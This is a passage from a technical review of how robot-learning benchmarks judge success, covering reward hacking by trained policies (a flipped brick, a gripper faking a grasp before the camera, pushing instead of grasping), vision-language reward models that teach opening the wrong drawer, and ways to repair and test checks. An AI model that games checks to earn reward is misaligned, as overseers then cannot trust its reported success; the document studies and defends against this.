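In the best-known early example, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. When both bricks started on the table and only the finished stack was rewarded, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack.

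The grasp reward tested for a grasp indirectly, by checking whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While the researchers were designing these rewards, one version measured the height from what they call "the wrong reference point on the brick", and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Later accounts identify this point as the brick's underside, which rises when the brick turns over. This is the same kind of gap between test and task that lets a tipped block pass a height test.

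In another version, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because stacking would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for the stack began. Both mistakes were in the intermediate rewards. When Popov and colleagues instead started episodes at points along a successful run, the arm learned to stack with a reward only for the finished stack.

The same year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained policies on human judgements. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a neural network trained to predict their preferences supplied the reward. In one task, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward depended on how the scene looked from one camera, so this case is not evidence about errors in checks on simulator state.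 A test for contact on both fingers would have rejected the fake grasp.

### The success check as the only reward

Recent methods start from a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, so they can often do without intermediate rewards. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives a run a reward of 1 if it passes the benchmark's success check and 0 if it doesn't. RIPT-VLA (Wan and colleagues) is similar and also uses only this reward.

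SimpleVLA-RL trains on groups of eight attempts at the same starting scene. It compares each attempt's reward *R* with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*R* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1 if four of the eight attempts pass, and about 2.5 if only one does. Training therefore reinforces a phantom success especially strongly on a task where the policy otherwise fails. A silent failure gets the same negative advantage as any other failed attempt in its group.

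Li and colleagues also encouraged the policy to try new behavior by making its actions more random during training. They removed a common penalty for moving away from the original policy because it can limit exploration.

Across 12 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, training raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 68.8%. On "pick dual bottles" it rose from 29.7% to 68.3%. That task's check has an unstated rule about the centre of the table, so part of the gain could come from learning the rule rather than from getting better at picking up bottles. The same check supplied both the reward and the score, so the score cannot separate these explanations, but rerunning the policies from before and after training with a repaired check could.

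Tests on a real robot show that much of the policy's improvement was real. Training only in simulation raised its average success rate on four real tasks from 17.5% to 38.5%. One task was "click bell", for which Song and colleagues found that RoboTwin 2.0's check can accept a gripper 2 cm from the bell. The policy's success rate with a real bell still rose from 30% to 60% in 50 trials each, a difference of about three standard errors. The policy had first learned from demonstrations of complete presses, and a reward for getting close to the bell probably improved its aim.

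The same paper shows how much the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a policy can already do. On five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, a policy that had seen no demonstrations of the task succeeded in 0% of episodes both before and after reinforcement learning, so it evidently didn't find a flaw in any of the five checks either. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%.

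### Pushing the can: a discovery or an exploit?

In RoboTwin 2.0's "move can pot", the robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration shows it grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. Li and colleagues saw that after reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place instead. Pushing also replaced grasping in tasks that require putting one object to the left or right of another. They call this shortcut "pushcut" and regard it as a more efficient solution that the policy discovered. They explain that grasping and pushing receive the same reward if the object ends up in the right place.

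Whether the push is an exploit depends on the instruction. Pushing the can is a true success if the instruction is to move it beside the pot, even though the demonstrators didn't do it that way, but a phantom success if the instruction is to pick it up. RoboTwin 2.0 words the same task in many ways, so an identical push could be right in one episode and wrong in the next. This is the same dispute over outcome and manner, except that training can turn an occasional difference in manner into the policy's usual behavior.

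Pushing may also work less well outside the simulator. A can slides when pushed near its base and tips over when pushed near its top. The limit is at a height of

*r* / *μ*,

where *r* is the can's radius and *μ* its friction coefficient with the table. The can's mass cancels out. For a can with a radius of 3.3 cm, the limit is 11 cm if the friction coefficient is 0.3, so the robot can push almost anywhere. If the coefficient is 0.6, the limit is 5.5 cm, and a push at the middle of a 12 cm can knocks it over. Li and colleagues' four real-robot tasks did not include the ones in which they saw pushing.

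A designer who wants the robot to grasp the can could reward the grasp separately. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does this for a task where the robot puts an object in a container: the policy receives 0.2 for a successful grasp and 1 for a successful placement, and loses 0.4 if the object leaves the container afterwards. This bonus favors grasping, but a policy could still learn to push if pushing succeeds more often. If pushing works 90% of the time, it receives 0.9 on average, while a policy that always grasps the object but places it only 60% of the time receives 0.8. If the check itself required a grasp, a push would receive nothing for the placement, but that requirement would be justified only if the instruction called for a grasp.

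### Have robot policies exploited a success check?

Wan and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a flawed test of simulator state learns to aim for runs that pass without completing the task. They add that researchers have so far shown this for language-model verifiers on reasoning tasks, not for robot policies.

The flipped brick is a counterexample to this claim about robots in general, because a policy controlled Popov and colleagues' arm and its reward came from a height test on the simulator state. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only the final success check of an established benchmark, because the faulty height test rewarded an intermediate step. Li and colleagues' pushing policy did learn from a benchmark's final check, but it is a clear counterexample only if the instruction required a grasp.

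Other reports concern errors in the simulated physics. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team, describes simulated hands that learn to exploit unrealistic friction, such as by pinching an object precariously between two fingers. The object is in the hand in the simulator, so a grasp check would be right to pass it, but the grip fails on a real robot. The team avoided the problem by turning the hand palm up and dropping objects into it, which favours grips that enclose the object. The team describes the exploit only in general terms and does not report how often it occurred.

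Yu and colleagues give the same warning about simulated contacts and limit what training can change. They freeze a policy trained on real demonstrations, then train a second network to choose among the actions the frozen policy can produce and make at most a small correction. The reward uses the same success condition as the evaluation. The method raised the average success rate on eight real tasks from 37.8% to 89.9%. The restriction makes strange new movements hard to learn, but a robot that sometimes knocks bottles into the bin could still learn to do so more often.

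Programs that write robot code face a similar risk. In *RoboAuto* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program for the robot, runs it in simulation, receives the benchmark's result and revises the program. On most tasks, the model may make up to 45 trial runs in 15 training scenes. It also writes its own tests for the stages of a task, and a separate auditor watches videos of failed runs to find out what went wrong.

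The auditor doesn't review runs that pass. If a program also passed its own stage tests, a phantom success could end the search, and the program could enter the library of skills for later tasks. Testing it in 50 new scenes wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those scenes use the same check. This weakness in the procedure isn't evidence that the program exploited a check.

Access to the verdict can also hide silent failures. The agent that Chu and colleagues tested couldn't see the check, so it had no way to learn that a drawer had to open by more than 140 mm. An agent that receives the verdict after every trial could pull the drawer further until it passes. Its score would rise, but the instruction would still not state the threshold.

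A policy can raise its success rate by exploiting the check or by getting better at the task, and the success rate alone doesn't show which happened. Finding an exploit requires watching the robot or taking a second measurement not used in training. The small number of documented exploits is therefore only weak evidence that exploits are rare.

### A learned reward compared with simulator state

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a second measurement in a controlled comparison. A simulated robot had to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the researchers counted it as a wrong-object failure.

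The researchers trained copies of one policy with three different rewards. Two came from vision-language models, which judge camera images against an instruction. One of these models, Robometer, estimates the probability of success, and the other, RoboReward-8B, gives a grade. The third reward came from the simulator and measured how far the middle drawer was open, with full reward at 54 mm. This gave the policy partial credit where a success check would give none. Each training run used 5,040 episodes, and the researchers tested the trained policies in 512 fixed scenes.

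The original policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator state | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

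The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points either side of these figures, so the increase of 1.6 points could be due to chance. Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the simulator reward. The difference also appeared on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training with the simulator reward. Success rates were 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

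The success rate alone would have made Robometer look effective. Even before training, though, Robometer could barely distinguish successes from wrong-object failures. It gave the success the higher score in only 54% of such pairs, when guessing would get 50%. With a random success and a random failure of any kind from the original policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, because in most failures the robot achieves very little and the failure is easy to recognize.

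Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalizes moving away from the original policy π₀. In the ideal case, the new probability of an execution *τ* with reward *r* is

π(*τ*) ∝ π₀(*τ*) × exp(*r*(*τ*) / *β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all episodes. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. Training therefore increased both, even though successes scored slightly higher. A version of this rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they had made seven of the predictions before training.

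In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with another cube nearby. In the arrangement that the rule had flagged, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 20% of episodes before training with Robometer and 69% after. Training on the true outcome, which required the correct cube to rest on the block without touching the gripper, eliminated this failure.

These experiments are good evidence for using simulator state when it is available. The code refers to the middle drawer by name and reads its exact position, so opening another drawer gives no reward. The vision-language models recognized that a drawer had opened but were poor at telling which one. Luo and colleagues got nearly the same improvement from Robometer when they used the simulator to return every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position before rendering the images. Success then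 rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points.

When a simulator-state check has a flaw, the same formula predicts that training on it will make phantom successes more common, just as Robometer made opening the wrong drawer more common. A true-or-false check gives a phantom success a reward of 1, the same as a true success and higher than the average unless every episode passes. The drawer task avoids this problem because the position of the middle drawer is almost exactly what the instruction is about, so the experiments don't show that training on a flawed check is safe.

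Policies trained on the middle drawer's position also opened the upper drawer 5.0 points more often, with an interval that just excludes zero. In some of these episodes, they opened both drawers and still earned full reward. The effect was close to zero when the researchers started from a different policy, so it may not be general.

Comparisons of this kind must also keep the result of the simulator's success check out of the learned reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) disables the usual rule that ends an episode at the first success, because ending early would reveal that the check had passed. Luo and colleagues' drawer episodes always run for 300 steps.

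### Demonstrations that pass a filter

Success checks also influence policies trained without rewards. MimicGen, as Wan and colleagues describe it, generates training data by dividing a small number of human demonstrations into segments, each tied to an object. It adapts the segments to new object positions, runs the resulting motions in simulation and keeps only the attempts that pass the success check. It can turn one person's demonstrations into thousands of training examples that nobody has watched.

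The share of bad examples in the training set depends on both the check and how often the generator succeeds, so the same check is a much less reliable filter for difficult tasks. Suppose the check accepts every true success and 5% of failures. If 50 out of 100 attempts are true successes, the filter keeps those 50 and 2.5 bad ones, so about 5% of the training set is wrong. If only 10 are true successes, it keeps those 10 and 4.5 bad ones, so about 31% is wrong.

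Silent failures have a different effect, because the filter throws away correct attempts. If a generator placed shoes on a mat in both directions, RoboTwin's check would remove every attempt that left the toe pointing right. A policy trained on the rest would learn to point the toe left without receiving that instruction. It would then score well on the benchmark, which uses the same check that filtered its training data.

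Some systems filter repeatedly. They train a policy on the accepted attempts, use it to generate new ones, and filter again, as in the bottle-and-bin example. A single round of filtering doesn't search for flaws in the check as reinforcement learning does, but several rounds can favour a shortcut in almost the same way.

### Why the ALOHA error rates are so high

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) measured how many bad episodes can pass a simple success test. The study used two simulated tasks for the two-armed robot ALOHA, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. A scripted controller did both tasks while the program shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed.

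The success test used only measurements from the robot's own joints, as a simple test on a real robot might. Bedi collected 500 passing episodes of each task and checked them against the objects' true positions in the simulator. Of these, 238 (47.6%) were failures in the cube task and 159 (31.8%) were failures in the peg task. A policy that imitated all of these episodes would learn from many failures labeled as successes.

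These rates don't apply to success checks that use the full simulator state. Bedi's test had no information about where the cube or peg was, whereas most benchmark checks read the object's position directly. The study used the object's position to decide which episodes were false successes, so a check based on the same rule would have made no errors by the study's standard. The rates also depend on how far the program moved the objects, since larger shifts cause more failures, and they come from only two tasks with one scripted controller.

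Song and colleagues' audit is a closer comparison for simulator checks, since their repaired checks rejected at most about a tenth of any policy's original successes on RoboTwin 2.0. Bedi's results are more relevant to the parts of a check that don't depend on the object. For example, RoboTwin 2.0 uses the gripper command to decide whether the robot has let go.

Bedi also tested whether a second program could find the false successes afterwards. The program found 97% of them in the cube task but only 65% in the peg task when it used the speeds of the arm's joints. It found 99% and 94% when it used the object's position and size in a final camera image. The joint-based results are probably too optimistic for a real robot, because they rely on differences in speed of around one part in a thousand, which ordinary sensor noise would hide. A simulated data set doesn't need this kind of program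 if its creators save the objects' positions along with the robot's movements.

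## How checks can be repaired and tested

For every defect that Song and colleagues confirmed, they have a simulated state that the check gets wrong and the line of code responsible. They use both to repair the check in three steps:

1. **Measure the physical state.** The check stops reading stand-ins such as the gripper command. A gripper holds an object if any part of it exerts force on the object, and has released it if no part does.
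2. **Match the conditions to the instruction.** They add conditions that the instruction requires and remove those it doesn't mention.
3. **Require persistence.** All the conditions must hold for one second.

The order matters because requiring a condition to hold for a second doesn't correct it if it tests the wrong quantity. The scenes, objects and thresholds stay the same, unless a threshold is itself the defect.

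### One placement check, before and after

RoboTwin 2.0's "place object stand" check, which accepted a computer mouse held 21 cm above the stand, amounts to this:

```
at every check:
    success = the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally
              and the last command to the left gripper is above 0.8
              and the last command to the right gripper is above 0.8
    if success: end the episode
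```

Applying the three steps gives a check like the following, with physics steps of 4 ms:

```
held = 0
at every physics step:
    near      = the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally
    released  = no part of either gripper exerts force on the object    (step 1)
    supported = the stand exerts force on the object                    (step 2)

    if near and released and supported:
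        held = held + 1
    otherwise:
        held = 0
    success = (held has reached 250)                                    (step 3)
```

Each step changes the verdict on a different state:

| What happens | Original | After step 1 | After steps 1 and 2 | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds the mouse in the air and has just received the command to open | passes | fails | fails | fails |
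| The mouse falls past the stand without touching it, staying within 3 cm horizontally | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| The mouse lands on the stand and bounces off | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| The mouse rests on the stand and the arm has left, but the gripper command is 0.7 | fails | passes | passes | passes |

A long object could still pass the new check with one end on the stand and the other on the table, if its centre were close enough. Requiring the object to touch nothing except the stand would exclude this. SimAudit also proposed a case in which the robot pushes the stand along with the object. The new check would accept that too, which seems right unless the instruction specifies where the stand should be.

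### What the validation covers

A repair can make a task harder than the instruction requires. Song and colleagues tested for this by running the scripted expert, and the repaired checks accepted 1,233 of its episodes. If they rejected none, the true rejection rate for such episodes is probably below 0.25%. A repair can also leave the original defect in place, so the 61 known defect states serve as regression tests, which programmers rerun after every code change. In both tests, the repaired check ran beside the original and only read the simulator's state, so both evaluated the same motion.

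The expert episodes cover only the expert's way of doing each task, so a repaired check could accept all 1,233 and still reject a sensible method that the expert never uses. The regression tests are also weak evidence that the repairs are correct, because the researchers had already seen the tested states when they wrote the repairs. The tests are mainly useful for catching later changes that bring back an old defect.

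The same team also decided what each instruction requires, wrote the repaired checks, and used them to measure the original checks' errors. Two people independently confirmed the 61 defects, but they reviewed staged states rather than the policies' episodes. If an original check and its repaired version share a mistake, the mistake appears as agreement in the comparison. Some defects almost certainly remain undetected, since SimAudit seems to have missed several strict conditions in RoboCasa365.

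Besides the $0.78 in model fees, the search takes 18 minutes per task, or about 43 hours for all 142 tasks run one after another. These figures don't include the work of writing repairs.

### A test suite for a new check

A benchmark designer can look for the same errors before releasing a task. The following tests cover the known types:

| Test | How to build it | Correct verdict | Known defects it would have caught |
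|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | Stop the scripted expert after each stage | Failure | The bottle that the robot lifts but never shakes; the gripper that stops above the bell |
| Valid alternative | Change something that the instruction leaves open | Success | The shoe pointing right; the digit 8 after a half turn; two bottles lifted away from the table's centre |
| A robot that does nothing | Run each starting scene without moving the robot | Failure | The RoboCasa task whose start and destination can be the same counter |
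| Near-threshold state | Put the object just inside and just outside each limit, in several orientations | A person decides | Fruit beside a tipped colander; a placed cup with the gripper command at 0.7 |
| Just after success | Continue for a second or more after the check first passes | Still a success | Three blocks that start to fall within 60 ms; a phone that tips off its stand |

The do-nothing test needs to be run on many starting scenes. When Chen and colleagues repaired the RoboCasa task, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to zero, so roughly a fifth of the scenes had probably begun in a successful state. At that rate, testing one random scene would have had about a 20% chance of catching the error, and testing ten would have had about an 89% chance.

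Tests near a threshold are the hardest to label because people may disagree about borderline cases. It helps to write down the intended verdict before running the code. Whoever writes it should work from the instruction alone, as SimAudit's model does when it first reads a task. Otherwise, the tests will probably repeat the check's assumptions.

Programmers can also test the test suite by deleting one condition from the check at a time. If every test still passes without, say, the release condition, no test covers release. Another test is to save a successful state and load it again. RoboCasa failed this test because it restored the objects but not the target positions. Chen and colleagues' repair saves both.

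### Stage scores

All these repairs keep a single true-or-false verdict. Stage scores instead give partial credit for steps such as reaching an object, grasping it and placing it. According to Chen and colleagues, VLABench and RoboDojo report stage scores alongside success.

Stage scores are most informative when success is rare. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks, each built both in simulation and with real robot arms. On the four hardest tasks, the model succeeded in none of 12 attempts in either setting. The success rate can't distinguish an attempt that turned a bottle cap partway from one that never touched it.

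The same experiment shows why partial progress shouldn't replace success. The researchers found that local progress often didn't add up to a finished task, and they used signs such as a turning cap only to diagnose failures. An average progress score can also hide whether a policy ever finishes the task. Suppose policy A always completes four of five stages, while policy B completes all five in half its episodes and none in the rest. A scores 80% and B scores 50%, although only B ever finishes. Each stage also needs its own test, which can be wrong in the same ways as the final one.

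### Formulas over the whole episode

A temporal-logic formula can describe events that leave no trace in the final state. With F for "at some moment", a basic requirement for shaking a bottle is

F (lifted and left and F (lifted and right and F (lifted and left))),

where "left" and "right" mean that the bottle is at least a set distance to that side of a reference point. The robot has to move the lifted bottle left, then right, then left again.

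Peng and colleagues use such formulas for safety rules. Before an episode starts, their program turns each rule into an automaton, which has a few states and fixed transitions between them. For "do not lift the jar until it is closed", the states are "open so far", "closed" and "violated". Lifting the open jar moves the automaton to "violated", where it stays. The program updates each automaton at every simulation step, so it records which rule the robot broke and when. It doesn't count a violation against the policy if it was present before the robot touched anything.

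For every trained policy, the formulas found violations in some successful episodes, which is good evidence that they add information. But their predicates come from the same simulator state as any other check. If "closed" has a loose tolerance, the formula will accept a jar with its lid resting on top. A single false reading can also cause a permanent violation. If a predicate falsely signals a violation at one step in 100,000, independently each time, about 3% of 3,000-step episodes will contain a false violation.

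### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can judge whether an episode succeeded from the instruction and a recording, without access to the simulator's state. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, two of them simulated. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.50.

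The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 both overall and on the simulated sources. The judges did well when the result was visible in how an object moved. On a set of assembly tasks, where success depends on close contact between parts, none scored above 0.60. Only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole. When the evidence was unclear, the judges tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this.

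Errors of this size would distort a benchmark badly. Suppose a judge is wrong about 23% of successes and 23% of failures. For a policy with true success rate *t*,

reported rate = 0.23 + 0.54 × *t*.

A policy that never succeeds would score 23%, and a true gap of 10 points between two policies would shrink to 5.4.

Two changes helped a little. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. On simulated episodes, the judges were scored against the simulators' own success checks, so a judge that recognized a phantom success would have lost points.

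These models seem more useful for testing a check than for replacing it. SimAudit's reviewer only has to judge close-up pictures of one staged state, which is easier than judging a whole episode from a distant camera. Using a model's verdict as a training reward is riskier. When Luo and colleagues did this, their robots learned to open the wrong drawer.

### Human comparison

People can judge tasks for which nobody has written a check. In Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities compared policies on real robot arms of the same type. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two policies without knowing which they were, and said which did better. A statistical model then combined the answers into a ranking. In its simplest form, it gives each policy a strength and estimates

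P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)),

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two policies. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The researchers extended this model to account for the difficulty of the tasks, because two policies look alike on a task that is very easy or very hard for both.

To test the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies in the pool on each of the 612 tasks, for a total of 4,284 episodes. The pairwise answers reproduced the ranking from all these episodes better than a conventional test with 44 episodes per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the same evaluators gave the progress scores behind the full ranking, so matching it isn't independent evidence that their judgements were right.

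A ranking also doesn't show how often any policy succeeds, since the best of seven could still fail most of the time. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one because it moved more quickly or confidently. These preferences are useful, but they mix how a policy attempted the task with how well it did. Atreya and colleagues note that they didn't test the method against evaluators who deliberately give false answers.

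### Does credibility fall as availability rises?

Wan and colleagues compare human judges, written rules, learned models and signals from inside the policy. They conclude that verdicts become less credible as they become more available, and hence that there is "no free checker". They call a verdict more available if it takes fewer resources, arrives earlier and can be requested more often. They call it more credible if a high score is stronger evidence that the robot did the task.

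Song and colleagues' results allow a rough test. If their repaired checks are correct, the published percentages give the balanced accuracy of the original ones:

| Benchmark and policy | True successes accepted | True failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, π0.5 | 98% | 92% | 0.95 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, LingBot-VLA 2.0 | more than 99% | 65% | 0.83 |
| RoboCasa365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 96% | 93% | 0.94 |
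| RoboDojo, VPP | 77% | 100% | 0.88 |
| RoboDojo, StarVLA (QwenOFT) | 17% | 100% | 0.58 |

Most of these figures are well above the 0.77 of the best vision-language judge, although a simulator check needs almost no compute and can run at every physics step. The comparison is only approximate because the episodes differ. The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo rows cover only tasks with known defects, and the last row is based on six true successes, of which the original check accepted one. Still, within simulation, the method that needs less compute is usually more credible, contrary to the rule.

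Wan and colleagues partly anticipate this. They describe written rules as inexpensive once the necessary state information is available, which it usually isn't on a real robot. Their rule about cost and reliability therefore fits physical robots better, because reliable judgement there requires people or careful measurement. Results from vision-language judges also give it some support. Three versions of Qwen3-VL, from smallest to largest, scored 0.53, 0.65 and 0.69. But models trained to detect robot failures did worse than all the general models except the smallest, so a judge's training matters as well as its cost.

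Repairs also follow the rule only in part. Reading the force on an object instead of a gripper command makes a check more credible with almost no extra work per verdict. Requiring a one-second hold also adds credibility, but it does so by delaying the verdict.

### What to report with a success rate

The table also shows why one overall error rate isn't enough. The repaired checks changed only 3.3% of LingBot-VLA 2.0's verdicts, but the original checks had accepted about a third of its true failures. The policy fails so rarely that a few wrongly accepted failures are a large share of all its failures.

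A benchmark can estimate both kinds of error by having people review a random sample of accepted episodes and another of rejected ones. Let *p* be the reported success rate, *a* the share of accepted episodes that the reviewers reject, and *b* the share of rejected episodes that they accept. Then

corrected rate = *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

For π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, with the repaired checks in place of human reviewers, this gives 0.462 × 0.898 + 0.538 × 0.016 = 42.3%. With 100 episodes in each sample, the reviews would add about 3 points of uncertainty either way. The estimate would then be too imprecise to separate policies with similar success rates, but precise enough to reveal a badly flawed check. Each policy needs its own samples, because *a* and *b* differ between policies. The recordings also have to continue past the first success.

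A benchmark that uses a distance limit to test for success should also publish success rates at other limits. It can do the same for the required holding time by recording the longest unbroken period for which each episode met the conditions.

Finally, a success rate should be reported with the exact version of the code that produced it and the version of the physics engine. Chen and colleagues list a commit identifier, which names one snapshot of the code, for each of the seven benchmarks they audited.

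### Whether the repairs reach the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues submitted their corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, and were still tracking them in September 2026. Their paper doesn't report that any had been merged. Song and colleagues released their repaired checks and the states that reveal the defects, but their November paper doesn't mention a response from maintainers.

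Until a benchmark adopts a repair, researchers can run both the original and repaired checks and publish both results. The original score can still be compared with scores in earlier papers, and the difference between the two results shows how much of the original score depends on the known defects. This works only for changes to the check, not for corrections to the instruction, the starting scene or an object's mass.
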